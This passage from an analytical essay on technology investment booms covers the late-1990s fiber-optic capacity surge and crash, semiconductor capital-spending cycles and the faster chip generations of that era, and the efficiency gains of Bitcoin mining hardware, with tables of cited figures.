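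*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) says the investment boom began in 1997 and attributes it to changes in technology and regulation. The boom therefore came too late to produce the optical amplifier, but it funded the work of turning laboratory methods into products and installing them within a few years.

### How fast capacity grew

The capacity of a fiber is the number of wavelengths it carries times the data rate of each. The table gives examples of commercial systems, with rates in gigabits (billions of bits) or terabits per second. These were not always the highest-capacity systems on sale. In 1996, for instance, the equipment maker Ciena already offered a system with 16 wavelengths.

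| Date | Wavelengths | Rate of each | Capacity of one fiber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 | 2.5 Gb/s | 2.5 Gb/s |
| 1996 | 8 | 2.5 Gb/s | 20 Gb/s |
| End of 1998 (announced) | 40 | 10 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s |
| 2002 | 80 | 10 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s |
| 2009 | 80 | 40 Gb/s | 3.2 Tb/s |
| 2013 | about 100 | up to 200 Gb/s | about 20 Tb/s |

Peter Winzer, an engineer at Bell Labs, reports that commercial systems doubled their capacity each year for about five years during the boom. Essiambre and Tkach (2012) report in *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* that capacity grew tenfold over the following decade, or 26% a year.

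Most of the extra growth during the boom came from adding wavelengths. In the systems listed above, the number of wavelengths rose tenfold between 1996 and 2002, while the data rate of each rose fourfold. Over the next eleven years, the number of wavelengths rose by only a quarter, while the rate of each rose as much as twentyfold. The rate per wavelength increases in large steps, but its long-run growth was steady at around 20% a year (Winzer, Optics & Photonics News, 2015).

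The total length of installed fiber, a separate measure, grew 30% a year worldwide before 2000 and 15% a year afterward, according to Winzer. The 30% was already the usual pace before the boom. In the United States, growth even slowed during the 1990s, from about 25% a year to 18%, according to Galbi's *Growth in the "New Economy"* (2000). Local telephone companies owned about two-thirds of American fiber and were adding less of it. New competitors expanded much faster, but from a small base. Galbi's national total ends in 1998, so it misses the busiest years of construction.

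Laboratory capacity records grew fastest before the boom, rising from 20 Gb/s in 1991 to 1 Tb/s in 1996 and 11 Tb/s in 2001. Laser Focus World's *OFC postdeadline sessions show technical vigor* (2004) reports that nobody announced a new record above 10 Tb/s through one fiber at the field's main conference that year. *The coming capacity crunch* (2009) puts the record at 32 Tb/s by 2009. This slow period is hidden in long-run averages. *Space Division Multiplexing in Optical Fibres* (Richardson, 2013) describes growth of about tenfold every four years over four decades, or a factor of 1.78 a year.

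| Yearly growth factor | Before 1996 | Late 1990s | After 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial capacity of one fiber | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.26 |
| Data rate of one wavelength | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total length of installed fiber | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| Laboratory record for one fiber | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.14 |

The first figure in the table covers the years from 1980, when commercial fibers carried 45 megabits (million bits) per second, to 1995, when the busiest routes carried 2.5 Gb/s on a single wavelength. The laboratory figures cover 1991–96, 1996–2001 and 2001–09.

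Growth in commercial capacity returned to roughly its old pace, but from a much higher level, so the surge was a level shift. Five years of doubling left capacity more than eight times higher than the old pace would have. The gain was larger if measured from the single-wavelength systems of 1995.

Cost per unit of capacity shows less sign of a boom. Galbi divided the cost of each transatlantic cable by its capacity and found $367 million per Gb/s in 1989, $33 million in 1995 and $3 million in 2000. The cost fell 33% a year from 1989 to 1995 and 38% a year from 1995 to 2000, a difference Galbi considers insignificant. The biggest drop came with the first amplified cable, TAT-12/13, which cost about a sixth as much per Gb/s as the cable laid two years earlier. Like the laboratory records, this series suggests that the amplifier contributed more to progress than the investment that followed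 it.

Most customers received little of the savings before 2000. The average monthly price of a line between American telephone offices fell from $161 per megabit per second in 1990 to $66 in 1995, but only to $56 by 2000. Prices on one new bandwidth exchange fell by 63% in under two years, but such exchanges handled only a small share of sales.

### The claim that traffic doubled every three months

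Many investors expected demand to absorb any amount of capacity because they had heard that Internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. An industry association traced the claim to a February 1997 press release from the carrier WorldCom and an April 1998 report from the US Commerce Department, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003). The Commerce Department report relied on data that ended in 1996.

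In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) found that Internet traffic roughly doubled each year except in 1995 and 1996, when the public discovered the Web and traffic grew much faster. American Internet backbones, the main long-distance links, carried 16 terabytes in December 1994, about 1,500 in December 1996 and between 20,000 and 35,000 in December 2000.

Over four years, yearly doubling multiplies traffic by 16, while doubling every three months multiplies it by more than 65,000. Coffman and Odlyzko showed that the faster rate would have become absurd. If it had held from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of the country's 150 million Internet users would have been receiving about 5 megabits per second around the clock, roughly 90 times the top speed of a telephone modem.

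The claim lasted partly because nobody could check total traffic. Before the breakup of its monopoly in 1984, AT&T published traffic figures to persuade regulators to approve its expansion plans, but its competing successors kept theirs secret. Some of WorldCom's numbers also used an odd definition. Galbi cites a report that the company's subsidiary UUNet multiplied capacity by distance, so extending a network from 100 to 1,000 route miles counted as tenfold growth.

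A British example shows how people could mistake new capacity for new demand. JANET, the network of Britain's universities, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States in May 1998. A press release soon reported afternoon usage above 80 megabits per second, out of a possible 90, and cited this as evidence of suppressed demand. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. On most weekdays, the link went from nearly 60% full to about 35%.

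Even a correct forecast might not have prevented a glut. Capacity per fiber was doubling every year and the length of fiber was growing 30% a year, so the network's potential capacity was growing by a factor of about 2.6 annually. Internet traffic was only doubling each year, and voice traffic, which was still larger, was growing by 10% or less. Dozens of companies were also building networks between the same cities. Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates for all American long-distance traffic at the end of 2000, including telephone calls, come to an average of 250 to 310 Gb/s. Galbi describes a product from the equipment maker Nortel, due that year, that could send 560 Gb/s through a single fiber.

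### The crash and the unused fiber

Hecht reports that a speaker at an industry forum in March 2001 counted about $250 billion in dubious loans for laying new fiber. A market analyst later estimated that network operators had spent tens of billions of dollars between 1999 and 2001 on equipment they didn't need. The optical parts maker JDS Uniphase, worth $181 billion at its peak in the summer of 2000, laid off about a fifth of its employees in April 2001. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12 billion in debt, and WorldCom followed six months later. Worldwide sales of optical components did not exceed $6 billion a year again until 2011, ten years after the boom's peak, according to figures from the research firm Ovum in Gazettabyte's *Optical transmission's era of rapid capacity growth*.

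The research firm TeleGeography estimated that by early 2003, only about 10% of long-distance fibers carried any traffic, and carriers were using about 10% of the wavelengths in those fibers. About 1% of the potential capacity was therefore in use. On the routes into Chicago, the share was 1.3%.

These numbers exaggerate the waste. Most of the cost of a cable route goes into rights of way and digging, so it makes sense to put hundreds of cheap extra fibers in the trench. Carriers buy the expensive transmitters and receivers only when they need another wavelength. Multiplexing also made many fibers unnecessary. Lightwave's *Success grows hand-in-hand with irony* explains that a new company could light a few fibers out of hundreds, meet rising demand by adding wavelengths, and leave the rest dark.

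Networks with working equipment were underused too, but less so. Laser Focus World cites an estimate that traffic filled 5% to 15% of fully equipped Internet backbone capacity. Carriers needed some of the rest because they keep spare fibers in case a cable breaks, and because Internet lines work badly when nearly full. Undersea cables, whose capacity is harder to expand, had less spare capacity. Carriers were using 2.7 of a possible 12.3 Tb/s across the Atlantic.

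### Why growth slowed

Robert Tkach, in *Scaling Optical Communications for the Next Decade and Beyond* (2010), writes that interest and investment in long-distance transmission fell after the crash, largely because systems installed early in the decade had capacities comparable to the total traffic on the network. Equipment makers had developed amplifiers for a second range of wavelengths, called the L-band, but the Japanese carrier NTT was essentially their only customer, which supports Tkach's explanation. *Capacity Demand and Technology Challenges for Lightwave Systems* (2006) still called for an urgent revival of basic research.

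But the cheapest way of adding capacity, packing wavelengths closer together, was also running out. Ordinary erbium amplifiers cover the C-band, from 1,530 to 1,565 nanometers, which is about 4,400 gigahertz of spectrum. It has room for 22 wavelengths spaced 200 gigahertz apart, 44 at 100 gigahertz and 88 at 50. Laser Focus World's *DWDM to permeate networks from access to ultralong-haul* describes manufacturers rapidly moving from 200 to 100 and then 50 gigahertz around 2000. Below 50, faster signals would have started to overlap, because a signal with faster pulses takes up more spectrum.

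The figures fit this explanation well. In the systems listed above, the number of wavelengths hardly rose after 2002, and in the decade after the boom commercial capacity grew only slightly faster than the rate per wavelength. Growth in laboratory records had also slowed between 1996 and 2001, when research money was plentiful and experimenters did not need customers for the capacity.

The full C-band therefore best explains why yearly doubling ended, but the lack of demand matters more in explaining why carriers waited so long to buy more expensive improvements. In 2005 and 2006, traffic grew 35% to 40% a year while investment in multiplexing equipment grew only 20% to 25%, according to the research firm LightCounting, which suspects that carriers were using up idle capacity. Traffic also grew more slowly than Coffman and Odlyzko had expected. They thought it could keep doubling every year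 through the decade and that this would roughly balance supply and demand within a few years, but Tkach describes the networks as only "becoming full" in 2010.

The effect of the research cuts is harder to judge. The cuts may well have delayed new systems, and the slow growth of laboratory records between 2001 and 2009 is consistent with that. However, the data rate per wavelength kept rising at its usual pace, and the next large improvement needed very fast signal-processing chips, which depended on progress in the semiconductor industry. More money for optical research alone might not have brought that improvement much sooner.

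### Coherent transmission and the Shannon limit

Until then, most systems had encoded data only in the brightness of the light. A light wave also has a phase, the position of its peaks and troughs in time, and a polarization, the direction in which it vibrates. A coherent receiver recovers all three by mixing the incoming light with light from its own laser. A transmitter can then send two independent signals in each of two polarizations. At 25 Gb/s each, the four signals carry 100 Gb/s in the 50-gigahertz slot that used to carry 10 Gb/s.

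Researchers studied coherent receivers in the 1980s because these receivers could detect weaker light, which would have allowed longer distances between repeaters. They abandoned the idea when the optical amplifier solved the same problem more easily. The idea returned in the 2000s, when chips had become fast enough to process the signal digitally and undo distortions picked up in transit. Carriers could install coherent systems on properly designed existing lines by replacing only the transmitters and receivers. The capacity of leading commercial systems rose from about 3.2 Tb/s in 2009 to about 20 Tb/s in 2013, a factor of nearly 1.6 a year.

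In Gazettabyte's account, Kim Roberts of Ciena says the amount of data that fits into each unit of spectrum grew gradually from 1995 to 2006 and faster once 40 Gb/s and coherent systems arrived. This is consistent with the doubling of the late 1990s, because much of the boom's growth came from using parts of the spectrum that earlier systems had left empty.

Coherent transmission has a limit of its own. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed how much data a noisy channel can carry without errors. For light with two polarizations, the formula is

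$$C = 2B\,\log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

where $B$ is the width of the spectrum and $S/N$ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Because of the logarithm, doubling the capacity of a given band requires roughly squaring the signal-to-noise ratio. Winzer starts from a typical ratio of about 300, which would have to rise to about 100,000.

Brighter lasers increase a fiber's capacity only up to a certain power. Beyond that, capacity falls because intense light slightly changes the glass, which makes the wavelengths distort one another. Engineers call the maximum capacity the nonlinear Shannon limit. Clearer glass would raise it in principle, but Winzer calculates that doubling capacity this way would require a fiber with a loss of 0.0005 decibels per kilometer, about 300 times less than the best available.

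A fiber can carry more data if it uses a wider range of wavelengths. By 2016 commercial systems using both the C-band and the L-band could carry up to 70 Tb/s. All the usable bands together might carry about five times as much as the C-band alone, though with higher losses and more expensive parts. *Why compensating fibre nonlinearity will never meet capacity demands* (2015) puts the practical limit for an ordinary fiber at 1,000 Tb/s.

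Beyond that, carriers have to use more fibers, or fibers with several cores. Winzer compares this to the chip industry's move to multicore processors after clock speeds stalled. Running more systems side by side adds capacity, but the cost and energy per bit stay about the same unless the systems can share components. Falling cost per bit had let carriers meet growing demand over the long term without raising their spending equally fast. Nokia's *Meeting the demand for optical bandwidth over the next decade* describes the company's newest equipment as already close to the nonlinear Shannon limit.

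### Cheap fiber for later users

Much of the boom's infrastructure was sold for far less than it had cost. Between 2000 and 2004, US companies sold more than $30 billion worth of international telecom networks to foreign buyers for about $4 billion, according to an OECD estimate cited by Caslon. The new owners had to earn a return on only about an eighth of the original investment, and new services such as online video could grow on cables that earlier investors had paid for.

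Fiber was unusually well suited to this kind of reuse because it lasts for decades and its capacity depends largely on the equipment at its ends, whereas AI chips become outdated within years. Winzer notes that companies had removed hardly any installed fiber by 2016, when the world had more than 3 billion kilometers of it. Laying a new 1,000-kilometer cable costs more than the multiplexing system that runs over it, so carriers had good reason to keep upgrading the equipment on old cables. Some early undersea cables were an exception. TAT-8, the first transatlantic fiber cable, had electronic repeaters on the seabed that limited it to a fixed data rate. Its owners switched it off in 2002, after fourteen years, when a single wavelength on a newer cable could carry almost eighteen times as much.

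AI data centers have since brought back very large orders for new cable. In August 2024 the American carrier Lumen reserved a tenth of the glassmaker Corning's worldwide fiber capacity for two years to connect AI data centers. In January 2026 Meta agreed to buy up to $6 billion of fiber, cable and connectors from Corning for its data centers.

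## Semiconductor booms and the faster chip generations of the late 1990s

Chipmakers went through a boom and crash in the same years as the telecom companies, but their technology followed a different course. During the 1990s, the time between generations of chipmaking equipment shortened from about three years to two. Spending on factories and equipment fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002, yet new generations continued to appear every two years until about 2014. Chip prices are a poor measure of this change. They fell unusually fast in the late 1990s and more slowly after the crash, partly because profit margins rose and fell with the business cycle.

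### How chip booms form and collapse

A chip factory takes 18 to 24 months to build and bring into full use, so firms have to order new capacity long before they know how much they will need. When chips are scarce, profits rise and many firms start building at once. Their factories then open at about the same time, prices collapse, and the firms cut spending so deeply that another shortage follows. McClean (1998), in *1998 capital spending trends*, estimates that chipmakers need to invest 21% to 22% of their sales to keep up with demand, and finds that they rarely stay near that level for long.

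Chip sales grew by 10% a year or less from 1989 to 1993, firms invested too little, and a shortage appeared in 1994. American companies built or announced only four factories in 1992 but planned fourteen for 1997, according to figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment rose 76.6% in 1995, Dunn (1997) reports in *After the rude shock of 1996, equipment sales seen flat in '97*. Some chipmakers ordered the same machines two or three times, which made demand look even stronger. In late 1995 the chief economist of Texas Instruments thought the chip market could pass $300 billion within five years. Four years later it was $169 billion, according to CIOL.

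The glut began in January 1996. Revenue from DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers, fell nearly 40% that year, while sales of all other chips grew 6% (*DRAM market down*, 2002). Demand for memory kept growing, and in 1997 customers used 98% more bits than the year before, but the average price of a chip fell 15%.

| Year | Worldwide capital spending on chipmaking | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 (peak) | $43.1 billion | McClean |
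| 1998 | $29.1 billion (forecast) | McClean |
| 2000 (peak) | $61 billion | Strategic Marketing Associates |
| 2001 | $44.4 billion | Gartner Dataquest |
| 2002 | $28 billion | Strategic Marketing Associates |

The first peak came a year after the best year for chip sales because firms were still paying for what they had ordered during the boom. The last three figures come from two Vision Systems Design news items, *Strategic Marketing Associates forecasts semiconductor capital spending to rise worldwide* (2003) and *Gartner Dataquest says 2002 marks the beginning of the road to recovery* (2002). Chip revenue had fallen about 37% by July 2001, according to the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004).

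Such swings are normal in this industry. IC Insights' *Semiconductor Capital Spending Rebound Fails to Materialize in 2015* (2016) lists six periods since 1983 in which capital spending fell by a double-digit percentage. After each of the first five, spending surged by at least 45% within two years.

### Moore's law and the technology cycle

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year. As the National Academies explain, larger chips contain more defects, so the cost per component is lowest at a certain number of components, and Moore's graph projected how that number would grow. In 1975 Moore changed the prediction to a doubling every two years. Many in the industry settled on 18 months because memory chip capacity was quadrupling every three years.

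The pace depends mainly on lithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon. A technology cycle is the time needed to shrink the smallest feature on a chip by 30%. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, each cycle halves the area of a transistor. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Leading Edge Semiconductors*, works out the effect on cost from a simple identity:

$$\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{transistor}} = \frac{\text{processing cost}}{\text{area of silicon}} \times \frac{\text{area of silicon}}{\text{transistor}}$$

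Processing a given area of silicon cost roughly the same for decades, partly because chipmakers occasionally switched to larger wafers, the discs on which they make many chips at once. If that cost is constant, a transistor becomes 21% cheaper each year when a new chip generation arrives every three years, and 29% cheaper when one arrives every two years. Memory designers also found ways to pack circuits more tightly, which raises the two figures to about 30% and 41%. The shorter cycle should have made costs fall roughly 10 percentage points a year faster, but the decline in prices sped up by much more than that.

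### Markups, costs and better designs

| Average yearly fall in price | Before 1994 | 1994–2001 | 2001–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips (from 1975) | 22.5% | 47.1% | 28.2% |
| Microprocessors (from 1988) | 30.0% | 63.1% | 40.5% |
| DRAMs (from 1975) | 28.4% | 48.3% | 11.1% |

These prices are adjusted for quality, so a chip that does twice as much for the same money counts as half as expensive. In the late 1990s, the price of a given amount of processing power halved about every eight months. Statistical tests confirm that the trend in microprocessor prices changed in 1994 and again in 2001. The evidence is weaker for DRAMs, whose prices vary more from year to year.

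Company accounts can be used to separate profits from costs. The markup on a transistor is its price divided by its cost. If a firm keeps a share $m$ of its sales as operating profit, its markup is $1/(1-m)$, so a 20% profit margin means a markup of 1.25. The cost per transistor is the firm's operating costs divided by the number of transistors it shipped. Intel made most of the world's microprocessors, and Micron was the largest American producer of DRAMs. Neither firm counted employee stock options as a cost, so the estimates below deduct the value of the options from profits.

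| Average yearly change | Price | Markup | Cost per transistor | Quality beyond transistor count, and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAMs, 1990–95 | −14.9% | +14.5% | −24.6% | −1.2 points |
| DRAMs, 1995–2001 | −53.6% | −14.7% | −45.0% | −0.5 points |
| DRAMs, 2001–04 | −11.1% | +10.9% | −24.8% | +5.5 points |
| Microprocessors, 1988–94 | −30.0% | +2.8% | −32.1% | +0.2 points |
| Microprocessors, 1994–2001 | −63.1% | −5.3% | −34.7% | −25.0 points |
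| Microprocessors, 2001–04 | −40.5% | +11.2% | −25.5% | −23.4 points |

The yearly fall in DRAM prices sped up by 39 percentage points in the mid-1990s. Changes in markup contributed 29 points and faster cost reduction contributed 20. Together these exceed the total by about 10 points because changes in markup and cost multiply rather than add. Both effects reversed after 2001, when changes in markup contributed 26 points of a 43-point slowdown in the price decline.

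Microprocessor prices began falling faster, but changes in Intel's markup explain only 8 of the 33 points of acceleration, and changes in cost per transistor explain less than 3. Most of the rest probably came from better designs, such as fast memory built into the processor, and from customers who would pay more for speed now that they used the Internet. Aizcorbe, in *Why are semiconductor price indexes falling so fast*, found a similar pattern in quarterly data for 1993–99. Intel's prices fell by an average of 24% a quarter. Lower markups accounted for about 6 points of that decline, and improving quality explained nearly all of the acceleration after 1995.

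The markup mattered more when the decline in microprocessor prices slowed. It accounted for 16.5 of the 23 points of the slowdown if the last period starts in 2001. If that period starts in 2000, the markup accounted for only 5 points, and slower cost reduction was the main cause.

Costs can fall more slowly even when technological progress has not slowed. Operating costs include research and administration, which are spread over fewer chips when sales collapse. A company also looks less efficient if it starts selling more of its expensive chips. Intel provided a cleaner series that covers only the production costs of leading processors. It shows the cost of a transistor falling steadily by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005, with no slowdown after 2001.

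Another set of Intel figures casts some doubt on that number. In 2015 the company showed investors a chart of its costs since 2002, which Flamm (2020) analyzes in *Measuring Moore's Law*. It implies that costs fell only 18% a year in 2002–04 and 16% in 2004–06, about half the rate in the earlier series. Flamm is wary of the chart too, because it shows the area of a transistor shrinking by exactly the same percentage in five successive generations, which looks more like a fitted trend than real averages. The dates when new equipment came into use are better evidence about the pace of technology than either series.

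### When the cycle shortened

The smallest features on mass-produced chips shrank from 10,000 nanometers wide in 1969 to 600 in 1993. That equals 7.9 successive reductions of 30%, or one every three years. Features reached 65 nanometers in 2005, after another 6.2 reductions, or one every 1.9 years. Between 2001 and 2005, after the crash, a 30% reduction still took only 2.1 years.

People disagree about when new chip generations began arriving faster. The industry's technology roadmap originally dated the change to the mid-1990s, but the 2005 edition moved it to 1998. The equipment dates point to 1993, and the dates of Intel's first products from each generation point to 1994. If 1998 is right, prices began falling faster about three years before the technology sped up. The roadmap's committee did not explain how it chose its dates, and Flamm finds the case for the mid-1990s more persuasive.

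Intel's own record makes the change look larger than it was, because the company was catching up. It had stopped making DRAMs in 1985 and fallen behind the firms that still did. Flamm calculates that Intel adopted new generations two years after those firms in 1989, three years after them in 1991, and at the same time as them in 1997. But catching up does not explain why Intel then kept to a cycle of roughly two years until 2014.

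Memory chip density is harder to reconcile with a faster cycle. In Flamm's 2004 data, bits per area grew 42% a year from 1976 to 1994, 37% from 1996 to 1999 and 40% from 2000 to 2004. He doubted whether the data included the most advanced manufacturers. If they did, memory makers received new equipment sooner but gained less density from each generation.

### Why the faster pace outlasted the boom

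The timing makes it unlikely that the investment boom caused the shorter cycle. Manufacturers introduced the first of the faster generations in 1995, so engineers must have done much of the work on it during the lean years before 1994. The 1997 and 1999 generations also arrived on time, even though capital spending fell by about a third between 1996 and 1998.

The crash of 2001 was a harder test because it hit equipment makers even more than their customers. Worldwide equipment sales fell from $47.7 billion in 2000 to $28.1 billion in 2001, Semiconductor Digest reports. Equipment makers expected only $18.9 billion in 2002, according to Semiconductor Business News' *SEMI survey shows '02 fab-tool market to fall 32%* (2002). The machines for the 2003 chip generation were probably well along in development before the crash, but the next two generations, which Intel adopted in 2005 and 2007,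 also kept to the two-year pace.

One reason is that firms cut spending on extra capacity more readily than on new technology. McClean expected Korean chipmakers to cut their capital spending by 61% in 1998, while Intel kept its at $4.5 billion, much of it for moving to smaller features. In early 2002 the industry still had a lot of unused capacity, but Gartner's analysts expected the most advanced factories to run short later that year. Flamm explained at a National Academies symposium that industry-wide figures hide this difference because they include old factories running far below capacity. A firm with too many factories can stop building new ones and still gain by converting an existing one to a cheaper process.

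**Equipment makers.** Pillai, in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, attributes the acceleration to companies such as Nikon, Canon, ASML and Applied Materials. In the model, these companies produce a stream of improved machines, and a chipmaker waits for several improvements before it switches, because every switch takes costly engineering work. It then uses the smaller transistors to fit more of them on a chip of the same size. The performance of its chips grows at the rate

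$$g = (1 + 2\alpha)\,s$$

where $s$ is the rate at which transistors shrink and $\alpha$ measures how well designers turn additional transistors into speed. The 1 stands for the direct benefit of smaller transistors, which switch faster.

| Intel | 1971–89 | 1990–2000 | 2001–08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in performance | 28.4% | 50.2% | 22.9% |
| Average time between new generations | 4.35 years | 2.03 years | 2.10 years |
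| Estimate of $\alpha$ | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

Performance growth slowed after 2000 because clock speeds stalled and extra processor cores were a poor substitute, even though the equipment kept improving as fast as before. Someone who measured progress only by processor speed would conclude that the acceleration had ended with the boom.

Pillai estimates that the equipment makers innovated about twice as fast after 1990, which seems too high. Together with Intel's better designs, that rate implies a 2.6-fold rise in performance growth, but the actual rise was 1.8-fold. The model treats all generations as equal steps, but the early ones shrank transistors by about 40% and the later ones by 30%. With this difference taken into account, the equipment improved about 1.5 times as fast after 1990 as before. That agrees with a change from a three-year to a two-year cycle and brings the predicted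 rise in performance growth close to the actual one.

Pillai argues that demand from the Internet boom could not have caused the acceleration. In the model, higher demand may lead a chipmaker to switch machines more often, but each switch then brings a smaller improvement, so the average pace stays the same. The actual improvements did not get smaller. This is a good argument about Intel's decisions, but it doesn't settle whether higher sales paid for faster research at the equipment makers, because their rate of innovation is an input to the model.

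A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals, measuring instruments and design software, and a delay in any of them holds up the rest. By the 1990s, separate companies made many of these products. American chipmakers, which were losing market share to Japan, had founded the research consortium SEMATECH in 1988 with a yearly government subsidy. In the early 1990s, it sponsored a roadmap of the problems the industry had to solve for each coming generation, to help new generations arrive sooner. Companies in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan later joined the effort. Flamm concludes that this coordination apparently sped up innovation for more than a decade.

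The roadmaps' own forecasts weaken that conclusion. Pillai notes that the roadmaps of the 1990s still predicted a new generation every three years, and that only the editions of the early 2000s recorded that the real interval had been two. The industry was therefore ahead of its published plan. The roadmap may still have helped by giving every supplier a date that its competitors would try to beat. Such a race continues in a slump because a supplier that slows down alone can lose its customers. Pillai leaves SEMATECH's role open.

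Competition between Intel and its main rival, AMD, is a less convincing explanation. Pillai cites research finding that AMD's presence reduced Intel's innovation, and AMD was catching up with Intel in the years when Intel's chips improved fastest.

The shorter cycle outlasted the surge in factory building, but it still depended on ever more research. A study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists found that the research behind each doubling of chip density rose 18-fold from the early 1970s to 2014, or about 7% a year. By Jones's formula, to double density every two years instead of every three, the industry would need roughly 50% more research at once, and would then have to increase research by about 7% a year instead of a little under 5%.

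### The end of the two-year cycle

Intel introduced its 14-nanometer generation in 2014 and did not expect to sell processors from the next generation until late 2019 at the earliest. According to a chart Intel showed investors, the cost of processing silicon had risen 5% to 8% a year between 2002 and 2012 and then 14% a year until 2014. The industry had planned to lower this cost again by switching to wafers 450 millimeters wide, but it never made the switch.

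Companies that design chips and pay others to make them also faced rising design costs. Flamm cites an estimate that the cost of designing an advanced chip rose from less than $30 million in 2004 to $270 million in 2014. Several of these companies complained that transistors were no longer getting cheaper as they used to. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometer generation for their graphics chips and stayed with the previous one for five years. Intel and others reportedly withdrew from the international roadmap around this time.

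Price data again conflict. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2018), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, estimate that microprocessor prices fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, compared with 6% in the official American index. They think the official method became unreliable once Intel stopped cutting the list prices of its older chips. Flamm believes that estimates showing no slowdown in Intel's price declines leave out important characteristics of the chips, and he finds a marked slowdown in his own index. Korean export prices for DRAMs fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose 2% a year until 2016. But three companies made nearly all DRAMs by then, so higher markups could explain some of the change.

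TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, has since led the industry. It began volume production of its 7-nanometer generation in 2018, followed by 5 nanometers in 2020, 3 nanometers in late 2022 and 2 nanometers in late 2025. These names no longer correspond to the size of any feature on the chip. Intel started producing its competing generation, 18A, in 2025 as well. The interval between TSMC's generations has grown from two years to three, and the improvements have become smaller. TSMC put the gain in chip density from 3 to 2 nanometers at only about 15%, whereas a full technology cycle used to double it.

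This slowdown happened during another investment surge. Evertiq (2022) reports that capital spending on chipmaking rose 10% in 2020 and 35% in 2021, and that IC Insights forecast a further 19% rise in 2022, to $181.7 billion. That would be the first three-year run of double-digit growth since 1993–95, and would bring spending to about three times its 2000 peak, before adjusting for inflation.

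## Bitcoin mining hardware and spending driven by price

Bitcoin mining machines went through more than a decade's worth of chip generations in about two and a half years. The first machines with chips designed only for mining appeared in January 2013. Those chips were made with a manufacturing process about twelve years old, but by mid-2015 their successors used the newest one available. The energy efficiency of the best machines more than tripled each year until 2013. Since 2016 it has risen by only about 25% a year, although far more money has gone into mining.

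### How mining turns electricity into money

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users' computers jointly keep the record of payments. Miners compete to add the next block of payments to that record. A mining machine combines the block's data with an arbitrary number, runs the result twice through a scrambling function called SHA-256, and checks whether the output, a hash, falls below a target. If it doesn't, the machine changes the number and tries again. Nobody knows a better method than trial and error, so a miner's chance of winning depends on its hash rate, the number of attempts per second. A terahash is a trillion hashes and an exahash is a million trillion.

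The winner receives new bitcoins, currently 3.125 per block, and some small fees. Every 2,016 blocks, the network adjusts the target so that a block appears about every ten minutes, however many machines are running. Adding machines therefore just splits the same number of coins among more machines. If the price of bitcoin doubles, every machine's revenue doubles the same day while its electricity bill stays the same. Buying machines then remains attractive until the extra hash rate has diluted each machine's reward.

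Electricity makes up most of a mining machine's running cost, so its energy use in joules per terahash (J/TH) determines whether it is profitable. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026) puts revenue on November 30, 2026 at about $25.70 a day for 1,000 terahashes per second. At that revenue, and with electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that uses more than 21 J/TH loses money. *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) reports that a week later revenue was below $20, which lowers the limit to about 17 J/TH.

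Mining machines also lose value quickly as competitors add their own. Taylor (2017), in *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware*, calculates that at the network's average growth rate until then, a machine earned 57% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months. Buyers were therefore willing to pay months in advance to be among the first to receive machines.

### From ordinary processors to dedicated chips

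The table gives figures for the most efficient machines. The first three come from *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013), and the 2013 and 2016 figures come from Taylor. The 2020 figure is rough, based on an estimate in Bitcoin Index's *The ASIC Efficiency Plateau* that energy per hash fell about 70% from 2016 to 2020. The last three come from CriptoNoticias, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) and Bitdeer (2026), a maker of mining machines.

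| Date | Hardware | Energy per hash (J/TH) | Yearly growth factor of efficiency since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | Ordinary processor | 4,000,000 | |
| October 2010 | Graphics chip | 210,000 | 5.4 |
| December 2011 | Programmable chip | 50,000 | 3.4 |
| January 2013 | Avalon, first dedicated machine sold (110 nm) | 9,100 | 4.8 |
| Mid-2013 | BitFury (55 nm) | 800 | 11-fold in about five months |
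| Mid-2016 | Antminer S9 (16 nm) | 98 | 2.0 |
| 2020 | Best machine of the year | about 29 | 1.36 |
| 2022 | Antminer S19 XP | 21.5 | 1.16 |
| 2024 | Best machine of the year | 12.0 | 1.34 |
| May 2026 | SealMiner A4 | 9.45 | 1.13 |

The early figures are uncertain. *A System Dynamics Model of Bitcoin* (2020) puts ordinary processors at 10 million J/TH and graphics chips at 1 million, a tenfold difference. *Bitcoin electricity consumption* (Neumueller, 2023) estimates that graphics chips were about 6 times as efficient, while the table implies 19 times. But every estimate shows efficiency rising several-fold within a couple of years.

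The first step, from ordinary processors to graphics chips, required no new hardware. Graphics chips were already on sale in 2009, and miners began using them in the fall of 2010, when programmers released software for mining on them. An ordinary processor uses much of its energy on circuits that handle irregular tasks, and mining doesn't need those circuits. Mining attempts don't depend on one another, so a graphics chip can work on many at once.

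Miners next used FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can rewire. This let them lay out the 64 rounds of SHA-256 one after another and start a new attempt every clock cycle. A dedicated chip, or ASIC, has much the same layout fixed in silicon, without the wiring that makes an FPGA flexible.

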